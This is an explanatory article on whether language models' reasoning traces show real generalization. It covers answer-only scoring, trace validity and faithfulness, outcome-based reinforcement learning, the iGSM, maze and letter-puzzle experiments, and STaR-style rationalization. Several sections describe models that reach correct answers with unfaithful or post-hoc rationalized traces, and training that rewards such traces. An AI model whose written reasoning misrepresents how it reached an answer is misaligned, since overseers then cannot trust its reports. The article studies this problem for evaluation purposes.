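# Reasoning Traces as Evidence of Out-of-Distribution Generalization

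## What a correct answer and its reasoning are taken to show

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a hard problem, most current models write out their working before they answer. This text is called a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. Researchers first used prompts such as "Let's think step by step" to get traces from ordinary models, and developers now train models to write long ones unprompted. Traces substantially raise scores in mathematics and logic, and they look much like a student's worked solution.

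That resemblance is why people read a trace as evidence. A correct answer alone might be guessed or memorized, but when the problem is unfamiliar and the answer follows a page of sensible reasoning, the model seems to have a general method and to have applied it. This inference rests on several assumptions, and each can fail while the others hold.

### Scoring by the final answer

A *held-out benchmark* is a set of test problems that should be absent from the model's training data. Scoring usually ignores the reasoning trace. For mathematics, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with the true value. This method is "simple but brittle" because a model can solve the problem and still be marked wrong for writing the answer in an unexpected format. The opposite error, a *false positive*, matters more here. It is a correct answer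 that counts as a success even though the model reached it through unsound reasoning.

Repeated attempts make false positives more common. Many studies use a score called Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any one of K attempts ends in the right answer. If a model can't solve a problem but guesses the answer 5% of the time, its chance of being right at least once in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares Pass@K with a stricter score that also requires sound reasoning, using a small model on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number. Pass@K kept rising with more attempts, while the stricter score was much lower and seemed to level off as the number of attempts approached 64.

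### What "out of distribution" can mean

Problems are *in distribution* when they resemble the training problems and *out of distribution* when they differ from them in some stated respect. The respect must be stated because problems can differ in many ways. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues sort the differences into task, length and format. A problem may require an unfamiliar operation, take more steps than any training problem, or present a familiar question in an unfamiliar layout. Within the task category, they also distinguish new combinations of known operations from operations absent from the training problems. An earlier review, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), found six types of generalization in the literature, including transfer to other languages and subject domains.

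A model can manage longer problems and still fail on a new format, so a claim that it generalizes out of distribution is incomplete without the kind of shift and the distance between the training and test distributions. Zhao and colleagues measure this distance by total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of problems and solutions. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They could control the distance because they built their own puzzles and trained many of their models from scratch. An outsider testing a commercial model usually has no access to the training data and has to guess the distance.

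### The inference in steps

Written out in full, the usual argument from a benchmark success to a general ability goes like this.

1. The problem is new to the model. This assumes that there is no *contamination*, meaning that the training data contain neither the problem, nor its solution, nor a close relative of either. It also assumes that the problem is new in the respect the claim is about.
2. The answer is right. This assumes that the answer key is right and that luck is an unlikely route to it. A coin scores 50% on yes/no questions.
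3. The trace looks like a derivation. This counts as evidence only if looking like a derivation and being one go together, and nobody knows that without checking the steps against the problem.
4. So the model reached the answer by the method in the trace. This assumes that the model used the trace and that the trace is a true account of what produced the answer.
5. So the method will carry over to other unfamiliar problems. This assumes that the method is general, and did not merely happen to work on this problem or this kind of novelty.

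The benchmark score is direct evidence only for step 2. Readers infer steps 3 and 4 from reasoning traces, often just a handful, and any weakness in the earlier steps also weakens step 5.

### One problem, three traces

Here is a small word problem. A bakery bakes 5 trays of 12 rolls, sells 36 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 4. How many bags does it fill?

The first trace has three steps: 5 × 12 = 60 rolls; 60 − 36 = 24 rolls left; 24 ÷ 4 = 6 bags. Every step follows from the problem or an earlier step, and the arithmetic is right.

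The second runs 5 × 12 = 50 rolls, 50 − 36 = 24 rolls left, and 24 ÷ 4 = 6 bags. The product is 10 too low and the difference is 10 too high, so the errors cancel and the answer is still 6.

The writer of the third trace already has the answer, 6, and needs steps that lead to it: 36 rolls at 12 to a tray make 3 trays; a tray of 12 fills 3 bags; 3 + 3 = 6 bags. The arithmetic is all correct, so the flaw is harder to spot than the one in the second trace. But the last step adds trays to bags, and the trace never uses the number of trays baked. If the bakery sold 24 rolls instead of 36, it would fill 9 bags, but this method would give 2 + 3 = 5.

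A final-answer scorer gives all three full marks. Only the first contains a method that would survive a change of numbers.

Zhao and colleagues found something close to the second trace in their letter puzzles. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and another moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applying both to APPLE gives CCYRN in either order. The researchers trained models on one order and tested them on the other. The models wrote the intermediate step for the wrong order every time, yet their final answers were always right. With other combinations of training and test data, the intermediate steps were always correct but the final answers were correct in 0.01% of cases, so the accuracy of one can't be used to measure the accuracy of the other.

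### Four properties to keep apart

| Property | When it holds | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The final answer matches the true one | An answer key |
| Valid trace | The steps form a correct derivation of the answer from the problem as given | The problem and the trace |
| Trace dependence | The answer changes when someone alters or removes the trace; this is a matter of degree | The model itself, to run again on altered traces |
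| Faithful trace | The trace truly reports what led the model to its answer | Knowledge of the model's internal computation, or indirect signs of it |

Reading a trace can establish only whether it is valid. Suppose a model has picked up the answer 6 from a leaked key and then writes out the first bakery trace word for word. The answer is correct and the trace is valid, but the trace is not faithful, because the key produced the answer. Such a trace is *answer-anchored*, meaning that it was shaped by an answer that was visible or already chosen. Writing that serves to justify an answer already chosen is usually called *post-hoc rationalization*. An answer can also depend on an invalid trace. A model that writes the second bakery trace may well take the 24 from its own faulty line and divide it by 4.

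Trace dependence has a direct test. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a trace off after each token, force the model to answer at once, and record the probability of the answer it would have given after the full trace. Writing p_k for that probability after k tokens and p_T for the probability after all T, they compute

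importance = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T),

where the sum runs over every cutting point and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the result is near zero, the model was about as ready to give its answer at the start of the trace as at the end. They pair this with a measure of sufficiency: whether a second model, reading the trace with any explicit statement of the answer removed, gives the same answer without the question as with it. Sufficiency is looser than validity, since the second model can fill in missing steps for itself.

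A cruder way to check whether answers depend on traces is the *answer-only baseline*, the score of a model that answers without writing a trace or was trained without traces. If this baseline matches the score with traces, the traces were not needed for that score.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the four to establish. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, define it as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used. Researchers cannot yet easily observe those mechanisms, so they look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model asked in separate conversations whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answers No to both, with a coherent argument each time. The problem is visible only when the two answers are compared. Arcuschin and colleagues call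 what they measure behavioural faithfulness. Consistency of this kind is necessary for a faithful account of the internal computation but does not establish one.

### The valid-and-correct rate

A natural repair to the benchmark score is to count only the successes that come with a valid trace. The *valid-and-correct rate* is the share of all problems that have both:

valid-and-correct rate = accuracy × share of correct answers with a valid trace.

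Suppose a model answers 160 of 200 problems correctly, an accuracy of 80%, and a checker finds valid traces for 120 of those 160, or 75%. The rate of correct answers with valid traces is then 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of all problems. The other 20 points of accuracy are false positives, meaning correct answers without valid traces. A second model with 70% accuracy and valid traces for 95% of its correct answers has a higher rate, 66.5%.

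A report of results should give both accuracy and the share of correct answers that have valid derivations. If the valid-and-correct rate falls from 60% to 40% on harder problems, the model may be getting fewer answers right, or fewer of its right answers may have valid derivations. Only the separate figures show which has happened. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) plots accuracy, the valid-and-correct rate and the ratio between them for small models trained on synthetic arithmetic problems, where a program can check each step.

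This rate measures how often the visible text would stand as a solution, which can differ from how competent the model is. A neural network does a great deal of computation for every token it writes, and most of it never appears as text. A model could work out internally that 24 rolls remain and still garble the line that is supposed to show it. Puduppully and colleagues say of their own results that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model. The rate can also overstate competence, because a model that recites a memorized solution from a contaminated benchmark gets full credit for a flawless derivation. The rate is useful to someone who wants to treat the text as evidence, but it does not settle step 4 of the inference.

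### Why training does not force the trace to be valid

Developers train reasoning models on their own traces, but this does not necessarily close the gap. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its precursor DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. R1-Zero produced 16 outputs for each question, and a rule-based program gave each output one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning inside the designated tags. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. A reward based on the result, regardless of the reasoning that led to it, is called an *outcome-based reward*.

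The training algorithm turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, then makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely. In the bakery problem, if 4 of the 16 outputs give the answer 6 and all 16 are properly formatted, each of the 4 gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the rest gets about −0.58. The valid trace, the trace with cancelling errors and the trace that adds trays to bags all get the higher advantage.

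Guo and colleagues did not supervise R1-Zero's reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and because they had found that neural reward models, including ones that grade individual steps, are prone to exploitation in large-scale training. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, which included example traces in a conversational style and a reward for keeping the trace in one language. These made the traces more readable, but not necessarily more valid.

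Two months after that paper appeared, DeepSeek researchers described the limitation themselves in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). They write that a model can reach the right answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors", and that models trained on final-answer rewards still frequently produce invalid proofs. To address this, they trained a second model to grade whole proofs, with 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor gaps and 0 for a fatal flaw.

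There is a serious argument that outcome-based reward favours valid reasoning anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, let α be the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer and β the same chance for an invalid one. If p is the current share of valid traces and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantage of a valid trace approaches

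(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

and that of an invalid trace approaches −p(α − β)/σ. Whenever α is greater than β, training pushes valid traces up and invalid ones down, even though no one inspects them.

The proof is simple, but the result depends on the assumption that α exceeds β. On AIME problems α probably exceeds β by a lot, because invalid reasoning seldom produces the right number. On a yes/no question, invalid reasoning gives the right answer about half the time. If a model has a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer even when the written reasoning is unsound, β approaches α and the training pressure toward valid reasoning shrinks to nothing. The theorem also concerns averages, so each invalid trace that happens to reach the right answer is still rewarded. Wen and colleagues do report supporting evidence. With another language model judging the reasoning, training improved the strict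 version of Pass@K for every K they tried, up to 1,024.

Yu and colleagues found a less reassuring pattern when they used outcome-based reward to train a model of 3 billion parameters on a broader range of puzzles, 40 tasks in all. Accuracy improved, but trace dependence fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had gained more than 50 percentage points. The results suggest that many of the puzzles needed no trace. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, models they trained to answer directly did about as well as models trained to reason. The results do not contradict the theorem, because neither trace dependence nor sufficiency measures validity.

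## Small models whose reasoning can be checked by program

Measuring validity requires checking every step of a trace against the problem, which no program can do reliably for ordinary prose. Several groups have therefore trained small models from scratch on artificial problems whose traces follow a fixed grammar, so a program can check every line. The researchers also know exactly what the training data contained, so they can say how a test problem differs from it.

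### How an iGSM problem is built

The best-studied case is iGSM, an unlimited supply of artificial word problems modelled on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) created it in *Physics of Language Models* to test whether models learn to reason or just memorize solution templates.

Their generator starts from a hierarchy, such as habitats, animals and organs, and picks the items that appear in the problem. Each link between neighbouring layers is a quantity, for example the number of manatees in each salt marsh. The generator then draws a *dependency graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity that depends on it. It writes one English sentence for each link, puts the sentences in random order and adds a question. Some quantities get no sentence. For example, the model must infer from the hierarchy that the total number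 of organs in a manatee is the sum over the kinds of organ it has.

Puduppully and colleagues give a small example. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have? All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The reference trace gives each quantity a letter:

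- ilea per manatee: w = 18
- manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
- salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
- organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16
- organs per marsh: z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14

The trace leaves out the walruses because the answer doesn't depend on them. The problem takes five operations, since stating a constant or copying a value counts as one. Researchers measure difficulty by the number of operations, so they can create a clean distribution shift by training a model on problems of up to 15 operations and testing it on problems of 20 to 23. Ye and colleagues also used different templates for training and testing, where a template is a solution with its names and numbers removed. They estimate that problems of 15 operations alone have at least 7 billion templates, far too many for a model with 124 million parameters to memorize.

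### The four checks

After parsing a trace, the program that Puduppully and colleagues use makes four checks.

1. Every name in a step refers to something defined earlier in the trace.
2. Each definition uses exactly the inputs that the dependency graph prescribes.
3. Each equation is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

The program separately compares the stated answer with the true one. In the manatee problem, 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the third check. Writing A + w for the organs per manatee would fail the second check, even though A and Q are both 21, because A is a number of manatees, not glands.

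The second check covers which quantities a step reads, but not the operations that combine them. In one problem, the model had to multiply the number of each kind of animal by the number of bones in that kind and add the products. It multiplied the crocodiles by the lizard's bones and the lizards by the crocodile's bones. The trace passed, although the model got 22 and the correct answer was 20. All 20 valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations had mix-ups of this kind, as did 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. A mix-up could also give the right answer by chance, so the counts of valid traces may be slightly too high.

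In other respects the checker is strict. One trace failed because it used a capital U where it had defined only a lower-case u.

### Accuracy and validity from 15 to 23 operations

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary step. They tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

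| Operations | Correct answers | Accuracy | Correct, but invalid trace | Share of correct answers with a valid trace | Valid-and-correct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 98.8% | 20 | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 83.3% | 256 | 92.5% | 77.0% |
| 21 | 3,185 | 77.8% | 397 | 87.5% | 68.1% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 67.8% | 595 | 78.6% | 53.2% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 58.0% | 750 | 68.4% | 39.7% |

At 23 operations the model answered 2,376 of the 4,096 problems correctly (58.0%), but 750 of those answers came with invalid traces, leaving 1,626 sound solutions (39.7% of all problems). There were therefore almost 50% more correct answers than sound solutions. At 15 operations the two rates differed by only half a percentage point, so a developer who checked traces only on familiar problems would have had no warning of the larger gap.

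Of the 750 invalid traces, 384 look fine to a reader who doesn't check them against the problem. Their names and arithmetic were correct, and the program found the fault only by comparing the steps with the dependency graph. Nearly all of the other 366 did not parse. None of the 750 contained an arithmetic error.

The most common fault that needed this comparison was a step that used the wrong inputs, which happened in 377 traces. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity equaled the right one, or the step gave the right result anyway. In 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In 20, the wrong value reached the last step and the answer still matched, and in the other 4, the model never used the wrong value again.

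Faulty traces can reach the right answer partly because of how iGSM is designed. There are only 23 possible values, so a wrong value often matches the right one by chance, and a single zero makes every later product that includes it zero. About 15% of the problems have the answer 0. With larger numbers and fewer zeros, fewer faulty traces would reach the right answer.

Wen and colleagues argued that rewarding right answers favours valid traces. Their theorem requires valid traces to be more likely than invalid ones to end in the right answer, and the counts also support this. At 23 operations, 1,626 of the 1,735 valid traces ended in the right answer (94%), compared with 750 of the 2,361 invalid ones (32%). Still, training on final answers would reward almost a third of the invalid traces.

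These figures come from a single training run. A second run of the same recipe scored only 47.3% at 23 operations, so the accuracy is uncertain by at least ten points. A third run with twice the training scored 58.5%, with a valid-and-correct rate of 41.3%. The share of correct answers with valid traces varied less, at 68%, 68% and 71% in the three runs. It is therefore safer to quote the finding that about three in ten correct answers had invalid traces than to quote the accuracy.

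### Swapped, shuffled and missing traces

The same researchers then changed the traces in the training data but kept the problems and answers the same. Unlike editing a trained model's trace, this shows what a model can learn from different kinds of trace.

One model was trained on problems and answers without traces, as a baseline. Another was trained on *swapped* traces, which pair each problem with the trace of an unrelated one. If this model did well, text of the right general form would be enough, whatever it was about. A third group was trained on *shuffled* traces, in which the tokens of the opening sentences were put in random order as a single block. These traces kept the relevant names and numbers but were partly unreadable.

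| Traces in the training data | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model trained on swapped traces wrote irrelevant reasoning but still solved 81.7% of the in-distribution problems. It answered a question about fish bones and another about a reptile enclosure correctly, after writing almost the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth for both. The model that wrote no trace scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text didn't help and may have hurt. Most of the in-distribution problems are short, and the network can solve short problems without writing out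 any reasoning. On problems with eleven operations, the model trained on swapped traces was right only 30% of the time.

On problems beyond the training range, the swapped model and the no-trace model both fell almost to the level of always answering 0, while the model trained on valid traces scored 83.3% and 58.0%. The content of the traces therefore mattered a great deal on problems too long to solve without writing out the steps.

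Light shuffling did not hurt performance, even at 23 operations, although none of this model's traces passed the checker. The model learned to begin each trace with a scrambled block, and one unreadable block is enough to fail a whole trace. But about four-fifths of each training trace was still an orderly derivation, and even the scrambled part could carry information. In one trace from the model with 30% shuffling, the opening block is gibberish but contains the values 13 and 22, which the model later assigns to the right quantities and uses in correct calculations. A model can therefore have a valid-and-correct rate of zero even when its derivations are mostly readable and evidently useful. Heavier shuffling did eliminate the benefit. With 75% of the sentences scrambled, the model usually failed to finish its output on the harder problems.

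### Mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) also tried swapped traces on mazes, where they helped enormously. The two studies share two authors, so they are not fully independent. The task is to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces are logs of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore and always takes the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. The log has a line for each cell that A* adds to the list and for each one it finishes with. A checker replays the log and rejects it if, for example, a line has the search entering a wall, or if the replayed search gives a different path from the model's answer.

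The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained on 500,000 mazes. On new mazes without loops, a model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%, one trained with valid traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. The swapped-trace models never produced a valid trace.

Models trained on swapped traces sometimes did much better out of distribution than models trained on valid traces. In another pair of models, both trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls, the swapped-trace model solved 95.4% of cave-like mazes with open chambers, while the valid-trace model solved 62.1%. But neither kind of model performed well after every shift. When the training mazes had no loops, the swapped-trace model solved 11.7% of the cave-like mazes and the valid-trace model solved none.

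Puduppully and colleagues suggest why swapped-trace models fail on longer iGSM problems but not on new mazes. A longer iGSM problem requires more steps that each depend on the previous result, and a network can do only so many such steps internally before it has to write something down. The new mazes rearrange the walls inside a grid of the same size, which may not increase the number of dependent steps. This would explain both results, but a direct test would require running swapped-trace models on mazes that need longer searches.

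Valmeekam and colleagues tested valid-trace models on longer searches, and the results look like those from iGSM. They trained on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, the model solved 67.8%, and 87.9% of the correct solutions had valid traces. On mazes with searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it solved 16.2%, and 51.8% of the correct solutions had valid traces. The share of all mazes solved with a valid trace therefore fell from about 60% to about 8%.

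They also continued the training with reinforcement learning, using the same kind of algorithm as DeepSeek. For the model trained on scattered walls, accuracy on similar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a result, the share of all solutions that were correct and had valid traces fell from about 46% to 39%, a decline that accuracy alone would not reveal. The loop-free model did not show this decline, and about 98% of its traces on familiar mazes remained valid. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make traces less valid, but doesn't always. The swapped-trace results suggest that little prevented the decline because a model can very reliably solve these mazes with an invalid trace. Wen and colleagues' argument therefore has little force here.

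The maze results also count against treating the length of a trace as a sign of effort, as readers often do. On familiar loop-free mazes, the length of the model's trace rose with the length of the real A* search, with a rank correlation of 0.98. On mazes with scattered walls, which were new to this model, the correlation was 0.02.

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) draw on results like these in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* to argue more broadly against reading traces as thought. They suggest that a trace may help because the training data contain a consistent pattern for the model to fit, and that the meaning of the text may not matter. One of the maze experiments supports this: when Valmeekam and colleagues swapped a small share of the traces, accuracy fell, but it recovered as the share approached 100% and the data became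 consistent again.

The iGSM results limit this explanation, because swapped iGSM traces are just as consistent as swapped maze traces but were useless beyond the training range. The evidence supports Valmeekam and colleagues' more modest claim that traces can have a meaning people can interpret but need not have one.

### Whether short solutions show planning

Ye and colleagues drew a much more favourable conclusion from iGSM, which is that the models learn to reason and even to plan. Some of their evidence stands up well to the later criticism.

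Their main score already counted a solution only if its steps passed a checker. Their model scored 76.8% on problems with 23 operations, after training on problems with at most 15. Correct answers with invalid steps can't explain that score, and neither can memorized templates, since the test templates were all new. Puduppully and colleagues obtained only 39.7% with the same recipe, and their runs fell short of the published results at every level beyond 15 operations. If 76.8% of all problems had a sound solution, at most 23.2% could have had a correct answer with an invalid trace, and perhaps far fewer did.

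Ye and colleagues also used *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. They froze the trained model, apart from a slight adjustment to its input layer, and trained a probe to predict whether a given quantity was necessary for the answer. They applied it after the question, before the model had written any of its solution. At 23 operations, the probe was right for 94.7% of quantities. Similar probes on an untrained network did much worse, which suggests that the information came from what the model had learned. A probe can't show that the model uses this information, but the result doesn't depend on assuming that the trace accurately reflects the model's reasoning.

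Ye and colleagues also inferred planning from the traces themselves. The model nearly always wrote the shortest possible solution, leaving out unneeded quantities like the walruses. They reasoned that to do this, it must work out which quantities it needs before it starts writing.

Puduppully and colleagues point out that all the training traces were as short as possible, so the model could have learned to leave out unnecessary steps by copying them. They trained another model on valid traces that computed every quantity in the problem, necessary or not. At 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces were as short as possible, compared with 99.9% for the original model, and 37.8% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to compute. Whether a model leaves out unnecessary steps clearly depends on its training data. This doesn't rule out planning, because a model may need to plan to imitate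 short solutions on new problems.

In every training problem, the question asks for the last quantity in the dependency graph, the one on which nothing else depends. A model that always worked towards that quantity would therefore appear to select what the question needs. To check for this, the researchers kept the text of the problem and asked about a different quantity, a test that Ye and colleagues had introduced. If the manatee problem asked for the number of salivary glands per manatee, the organ totals would be unnecessary, but a model that always works towards the last quantity would compute them anyway.

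Re-asking produced more unnecessary steps. At 20 operations, the share of correct answers whose traces contained at least one rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version of iGSM with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary steps were on the path to the original final quantity, far more than random selection would produce, since only 18% to 28% of the available unnecessary quantities were on that path.

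Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the shortness of the solutions fails this test, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. Even in the harder version, more than 90% of the correct answers to re-asked questions had no unnecessary steps. A model that ignored the new question and worked towards the usual answer would have included unnecessary steps in most of its traces. The model seems to select quantities based on the question asked, with a bias towards the usual question.

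The probes gave similar results. Ye and colleagues examined the unnecessary quantities that their model computed for re-asked questions. At 23 operations, the probe had wrongly marked 64% of them as necessary before the solution began. Errors in the text often matched errors in the internal record that the probe read, so the traces reflected some of the model's internal computation. But that record may have come partly from a habit of working towards the usual final quantity. A reader could not have guessed this habit from the short solutions to ordinary questions.

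### Letter puzzles and combinations of known steps

Zhao and colleagues found much worse results with letter puzzles. Their system, DataAlchemy, generates strings of two to six letters and applies simple operations to them, mostly shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and moving the first letter to the end. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and tested them on four kinds of task. The score is the share of outputs in which both the intermediate steps and the answer are right.

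| Task in the test | Fully correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of operations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of operations that were both in training | 0.01% |
| One operation from training and one new one | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

The results in the last two rows are unsurprising, since nothing in the training data showed the models how the new operation worked. The second row is more serious, because correct intermediate steps led to wrong answers. According to Zhao and colleagues, the models fell back on the most similar combination from training. Suppose a model must shift each letter of APPLE by 13 places twice, but in training it saw only one shift followed by moving the first letter to the end. It correctly writes NCCYR after the first shift, then moves the N to the end and answers CCYRN. A second shift would have given APPLE. Every line before the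 answer is correct, but the trace as a whole is not a valid derivation.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length and format of the problems, and they conclude that performance drops with distance from the training data for task, length and format alike. They support this with a theorem. If the loss (the penalty for errors) always lies between 0 and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/2n),

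where Δ is the total variation distance between training and test data and n is the number of training examples. The theorem only sets a ceiling on the test loss. Once Δ reaches 0.5 the middle term alone equals B, the worst possible loss, so the ceiling rules out nothing. It certainly doesn't imply that a model must fail when the distance is large. In iGSM, problems of 20 operations and problems of 23 are both at the maximum distance of 1 from the training data, because there is no overlap, and yet accuracy was 83.3% on one and 58.0% on the other.

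A more likely reason for the difference between the two sets of results is the variety of the training data. In the test of new combinations, the letter-puzzle models had seen only three combinations of two operations, which is little evidence that operations combine freely. The iGSM models saw a very wide range of dependency graphs. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a tiny share of the missing cases to the training data, about 0.015%, was enough for a model to learn an unseen task quickly. This could mean that the model already had most of the skill, or that it learns missing cases easily once it is shown an example. In either case, the model did fail before that extra training, and a reader could infer almost nothing about the answer from a correct intermediate step.

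### How traces can help a model generalize

Training on valid traces raised accuracy on long iGSM problems far above the answer-only baseline. *Learning Minimal Contexts* proposes one possible explanation for why traces can have this effect, based on small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. It hypothesizes that a model generalizes when it can predict each token from a few relevant earlier tokens and ignore the rest. A trace makes this possible by splitting a problem into small steps. To compute z = A × m in the manatee problem, a model needs only the values of A and m, whether the problem has five sentences or twenty. The study measured which tokens influenced each prediction. Training on traces led models to rely on small, stable sets of relevant tokens, and these models performed robustly outside the training range. Keeping the input format uniform helped further, but worked examples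 in the prompt were not necessary.

*CoT Information* (2025) supports this with a theoretical argument that traces let a model learn basic skills and how to combine them, while training on answers alone teaches only a mapping from inputs to outputs. This advantage should be large when the training problems are varied enough, which fits the contrast between iGSM and the letter puzzles. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) tested models on parity problems, which ask whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Models that had to infer the rule from examples without writing traces struggled as the number of tasks grew, even when they had trained on the same tasks and only the inputs were new.

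Training on valid traces makes it possible for a model to learn a general method but doesn't guarantee that it will. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare an ordinary model, which can see its whole trace at every step, with one that solves each subtask in isolation. The two learn about equally well on familiar problems. But the ordinary model can fit the training data with a shortcut that relies on text outside the current subtask, and this shortcut fails when the surrounding text changes. According to their analysis, training produces the shortcut when it is simpler than the true rule, even though the model can represent both. A model that sees the whole trace may or may not learn to use only the text its current subtask needs. This would be hard to tell from a trace on a familiar problem, where the shortcut and the true rule lead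 to the same text.

### From small models to large ones

Small models are good for showing that something can happen and what causes it. The iGSM experiments had no contamination, no faulty training traces and no reward for hiding anything, yet answer correctness and trace validity still diverged as the problems got longer. Researchers can also routinely retrain a small model on swapped traces to see which part of its ability disappears, which nobody can do with a frontier model.

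These rates do not transfer to large models. The figure of 31.6% of correct answers with invalid traces depends on arithmetic modulo 23, on a model that fell short of the published recipe, and on a checker that fails a trace for one wrong letter. Puduppully and colleagues say that direct extrapolation to frontier systems is unwarranted. Large models learn from a vast amount of human writing and then from reinforcement learning. Their traces contain false starts and corrections, so a checker that required every line to be right would reject many traces that end in a good argument.

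Even the direction of the effect of model size is unclear. A larger network may write more accurate steps, but it may also be able to do more of the computation internally, as the no-trace model did on short problems. The accuracy of the written steps would then matter less for getting the answer right.

Some evidence comes from larger models. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, on valid and swapped maze traces and got results largely consistent with those from their small models. They warn that its unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. Zhao and colleagues extended their tests to models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and report the same dependence on distance from the training data. Ye and colleagues noticed in 2024 that GPT-4 and GPT-4o made some of the same errors on iGSM as their small models, such as computing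 unnecessary quantities or trying to compute a quantity before its inputs were ready. The GPT models are now several generations old, and the larger models in the other two studies are far smaller than a frontier system.

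## Training on explanations written from the answer

A program wrote all the training traces for the iGSM and maze experiments, but no program can do this for most real questions. Large collections of questions come with answers but no worked reasoning, and paying people to write it is expensive. Developers therefore often give a language model both the question and the answer, ask for the reasoning that connects them, and train a model on the result. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reverse chain-of-thought generation*. These traces are answer-anchored because the model sees the answer before writing them, which may affect both what the trained model can solve and how convincing its own traces look.

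### STaR and its hints

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) made the practice part of a training loop. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write a short rationale and an answer for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. The loop eventually stalls because a question the model always gets wrong adds nothing to its training.

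To fix this, they added a step they called *rationalization*. For each question the model got wrong, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale again. If the output ended in the marked answer, they added the rationale to the training data with the hint deleted, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". Checking the final answer does little to filter these rationales, since the model can copy the marked answer.

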